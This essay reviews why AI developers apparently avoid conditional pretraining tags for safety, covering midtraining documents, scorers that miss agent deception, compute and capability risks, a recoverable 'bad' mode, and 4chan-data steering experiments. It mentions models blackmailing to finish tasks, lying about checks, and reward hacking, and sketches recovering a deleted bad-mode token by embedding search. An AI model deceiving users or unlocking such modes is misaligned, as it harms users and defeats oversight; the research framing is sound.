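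The largest gap in the evidence is reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not test, although they describe it as a substantial part of post-training compute at frontier developers. Anthropic did find that the effect of its documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But a commenter on *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained*, a post that welcomed Anthropic's use of such documents, objected that this training was only for harmlessness. Training for helpfulness or difficult tasks might erode the effect, since a model may blackmail someone to complete its task. A developer therefore has little public evidence that tags in pretraining would have a lasting effect on its product.

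### Scores that miss deception

The 2023 scorers measured toxicity, personal data and code style, all of which a program can look for in a single sentence or line. A scorer that sees only one sentence can't detect deception that depends on facts outside it. "I have checked all the backups" looks harmless, but it is a lie if the agent that wrote it never ran the check. Similarly, deleting a folder may be what the user asked for or a serious breach of instructions, depending on what the user wrote several pages earlier.

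The pretraining corpus is a further obstacle. Most web pages contain no AI agent that could exceed its instructions, so true cases would be very rare and most of the pages a scorer flagged would be false alarms. The pages that do describe such agents are largely fiction and safety research, and it is not obvious which of them should get the "bad" tag. A story in which a machine deceives its makers may be a warning, and a research paper may describe an attack in order to prevent it.

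Anthropic's filtering experiment supports this explanation. The preference model's scores were a poor guide to behaviour in tempting situations, and a tag based on them would have the same flaw.

Conditional pretraining can, however, be applied to texts longer than a sentence and to properties other than toxicity. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a version in which developers label whole stories about AI as "good" or "bad". According to the article, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic examples, whereas a model trained with labels can recognise the pattern of a "bad" story and group unlabelled stories that fit it with the labelled ones.

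That advantage depends on how the developer treats the stories it misses. In the 2023 scheme nearly every sentence got a tag, so a missed story would wrongly be tagged "good", and the model would learn to associate such stories with that tag. The model could generalise as the article describes only if doubtful text were left untagged. Nobody is known to have published an experiment that tried this with stories about AI. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, an essay on the risk of training models on such stories, listed conditional pretraining among the methods to test on a small model.

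The closest existing experiment used a token for a character instead of a rating. Tice and colleagues worked with Hyperstition, a project that produces stories about well-behaved AI, to add a new token in midtraining that appeared only in positive roles in fiction. The model made somewhat fewer misaligned choices than the baseline when the prompt told it that it was this character. The synthetic documents worked better, but Tice and colleagues estimate that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how to behave, so the weaker result may not be due to the token.

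Experiments with small models can't settle a more basic objection, which applies to both tags and documents. One commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* argued that a capable agent with its own goals would find power useful whatever it had read about AI, and that better training text would only hide the early signs.

The explanation fits recent models better than those from 2023, when offensive output was still a leading concern. It also fits Anthropic's choice of method, since a person or a model can write a document about an agent that declines to deceive its user even when no scorer can reliably find such documents on the web.

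### Preferences that change faster than the model

Tags fix a definition of "good" before training begins. Suppose a developer tags all advice about medicine doses as "bad" and decides a year later that its assistant should give that advice. The model has already learned to keep it out of "good" text, so the developer has to train against its own tags or pretrain again. A developer that relies on post-training can change the example answers and have a new version much sooner.

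Stored numerical scores reduce the problem for the next model. In an online discussion of the 2023 paper, one reader proposed developing the scorer through cheap finetuning experiments and using it in pretraining only once it had worked well there. This would catch mistakes made during development, but it wouldn't help if the developer changed its policy after the model was finished. A developer could also limit tags to properties on which its views rarely change, such as slurs or leaked addresses. Toxicity, the property Google chose for PaLM 2, fits that description.

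Midtraining offers more flexibility. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec, a written description of how the model should behave. This training came after pretraining and before the finetuning that teaches the behaviour directly. Two models with identical finetuning could end up with different values, depending on the spec in the documents. With this method, a developer that revises its spec can write new documents and repeat the later stages on the same base model.

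Anthropic seems to train Claude in this order, despite the title of *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained*. A commenter pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's account places the documents in pretraining, where Korbak's and Maini's groups made their changes, and the reply was that "Alignment Midtrained" might be more accurate. It is hard for outsiders to tell which stage the documents belong to, because Anthropic doesn't release its base models, and the same documents could count as midtraining or as the first step of post-training depending on their number and the learning rate.

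This makes the explanation plausible for pretraining, but a developer could also add tags in midtraining, where changing them would take much less compute. In 2023, tags added late in training did worse than tags added early, but part of that gap may be avoidable. So fast-changing preferences don't explain why developers would avoid tags altogether.

### The risk of spoiling an expensive run

Studies of source and quality tags suggest that tagging itself causes little loss of capability. They don't cover harm tags in a frontier model, and PaLM 2, the only public precedent, doesn't settle whether such tags would reduce its capability. When a reader asked whether the 2023 results would hold for models with billions of parameters, the researchers replied that they weren't sure.

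A small risk of having to repeat a pretraining run can outweigh the cost of tagging the data. Suppose, using an invented price and risk, that a run costs $100 million and there is a 2% chance that tags damage the model so badly that the developer has to start again. The expected loss is $2 million, while scoring and tagging the sentences in a tenth of the corpus would add only about 0.56% to the compute, or $560,000. If the finished assistant seems no safer with tags than without them, a manager has little reason to accept either the expense or the risk.

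The 2023 results showed an unexplained loss in coding ability, which frontier developers would be very reluctant to accept. A developer would have to find the cause before committing to tags.

Developers can limit this risk, though. They can compare tagged and untagged models at several smaller sizes and check whether any loss grows with scale. They can also tag only part of the data, as Google did. StepFun accepted a similar risk with its source tags. The lack of public tests at frontier scale is a reason for caution, but it exists partly because no frontier developer is known to use the method. Outsiders don't know whether the companies have run such tests privately.

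Adding documents may also reduce a model's capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that average benchmark accuracy fell by up to 4 points. Anthropic still uses such documents, perhaps because it adds them after the base model has been trained, when a bad result would waste a short stage of training instead of the whole run.

### The "bad" mode

A model trained with tags has to learn what "bad" text looks like, and anyone who can set the tag can ask for it. The 2023 researchers confirmed in an online exchange that their models tended to write toxic text after the "bad" tag, even though most sentences with that tag in training had been ordinary. They had not systematically compared what the models could do under each tag. Rallio demonstrated a switch between a helpful and an unhelpful chatbot, which worked even in a base model with no examples of chatbots in its training data.

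In the same exchange, a reader suggested deleting the "bad" token from the vocabulary and from the model's parameters just before release. Anyone who wanted the mode back would then have to rediscover the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The researchers liked the idea and suggested also blocking the corresponding direction in the model's internal activations. When asked how, they thought subtracting the embedding might sometimes work. Nobody in the exchange reported an experiment testing either proposal.

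Deleting the token would stop a casual user, but probably not a determined one with access to the weights. That person could freeze the rest of the model and search for a new embedding that makes a few hundred toxic sentences likely. The knowledge of how to write such sentences is spread through the whole network, so it remains after the token is deleted. Hostile prompts can also elicit toxic text, as the 2023 attacks on models prompted with the "good" tag showed.

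Tests of inoculation prompting, in which an instruction in the prompt acts as the "bad" tag, point to a related problem. On three datasets, models finetuned this way behaved normally on ordinary prompts but misbehaved when a prompt contained the training instruction. In related tests with GPT-4.1, cues from the training prompts were enough to trigger the behaviour. If control tokens work the same way, text that often followed the "bad" tag could trigger the bad mode even after the token is removed.

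Still, this is a weak explanation for the absence. Any model trained on unfiltered web text can produce insults with the right prompt, so tags only make an existing ability easier to reach. A company that serves a model through its own interface can refuse control tokens in users' messages, though the problem is more serious for a developer that publishes its weights. Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting in Claude's training despite the similar risk, which suggests that developers can accept a label tied to bad behaviour.

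### Bad text without tags

A developer might also leave bad text untagged because it helps later training. The evidence for this comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Their idea is that a network with more concepts to represent than dimensions has to store some of them in overlapping directions. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, they define its entanglement as

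E(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or its opposite. If a model has seen few insults, for example, its direction for insults might overlap with its direction for informal speech, and suppressing one would then damage the other. In a toy network with 4 dimensions and 12 concepts, the entanglement of rare concepts fell as the researchers added data about them.

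They then trained language models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a collection of cleaned web text, and on posts from the message board 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points, for totals of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mixture twice. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations separated toxic from harmless text about one percentage point better in the model with 25% 4chan posts than in the model trained only on C4.

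The main test was whether toxicity became easier to remove. For this they used steering, which shifts the activations of 30 selected parts of the network away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO). Google's Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100 for toxicity on two sets of prompts, and prediction loss on ordinary text measured the damage to general ability. Lower is better in every column:

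| Model | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean text, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean text, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Toxicity score before each sentence | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Toxic or non-toxic label before each sentence | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
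| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic but also easier to correct. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored about the same on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean model did with medium steering, and it scored much better on ToxiGen, all at a lower prediction loss. With heavier steering, at a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was still far ahead on ToxiGen but slightly behind on RealToxicityPrompts. Steering that heavily also makes the model considerably worse at prediction, since a rise in loss from 2.60 to 2.85 means it gives the correct next token about 22% less probability on average.

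The result for DPO matters more to developers, because DPO is a common form of post-training. With 10% 4chan posts, the score after DPO on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high as with clean text, at almost the same loss. After supervised finetuning, the score fell much less, from 28.0 to 25.8. The benefit of 4chan posts levelled off at 10% to 15%. The group also ran an automated search for harmful prompts against the strongly steered models. It succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the clean model and on 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

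Li and colleagues present their method as a simpler alternative to tags. Both tagged models in the table do worse than the 4chan model with weak steering, even though the tags came from the Perspective API, which also scored the output. But the comparison probably puts tags at a disadvantage. The paper describes tagging as an approach that doesn't add toxic data, so the tagged models seem to have learned from clean text, with little for a "toxic" label to mark. A fairer test would tag the mixture with 10% 4chan posts. Without that test, we can't tell whether tags would add anything to the benefit of the toxic text itself.

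In 2023, Korbak and colleagues also argued for keeping bad text, and the 4chan experiment provides another reason to do so. Its results are in some tension with their Fresh Start Hypothesis that bad behaviour is hard to forget, because a model that had learned more of it without any label was easier to correct. However, Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text, not when tags appeared, so they didn't test the hypothesis itself.

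A similar argument exists for text about misbehaving AI. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* suggested that a model that had never read about reward hacking would be less likely to try it, but worse at recognising it and correcting itself if training accidentally rewarded it. Tice and colleagues replied that they don't expect to recommend filtering out text about AI, partly because models trained without it might give poor advice on AI risk.

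These are arguments for keeping bad text, but a developer can both keep it and tag it. They also fit poorly with what developers do. A developer persuaded by the 4chan study would filter less, but Anthropic reports that it filters its training data. The study also appeared in 2025, so it can't explain decisions made in the two years before.

### Compute and awareness

Compute is among the least convincing explanations, because scoring and tagging would take only a few per cent of a large model's training compute. Keeping tags consistent through the later training stages could be a greater burden, and estimates of GPU-hours don't include that work.

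Ignorance of the method is even less likely, at least at Anthropic and Google. Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, two of the 2023 paper's eight authors, listed Anthropic among their affiliations, and the paper gives Perez's Anthropic address for correspondence. Google used control tokens in PaLM 2 within months of the paper's first appearance. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind later cited the paper in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* when he proposed changes to pretraining data. OpenAI has advertised a research position in pretraining safety, which shows interest in the general area but not necessarily in tags.

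But a company can employ people who know a method even if its pretraining team has never seriously considered it. Tice and colleagues say alignment research focuses mainly on post-training because researchers assume that pretraining produces a fairly neutral starting point. If pretraining teams shared that assumption, they may have left safety to post-training teams and never compared the two approaches. Public documents can't show whether this happened, though former employees could say.
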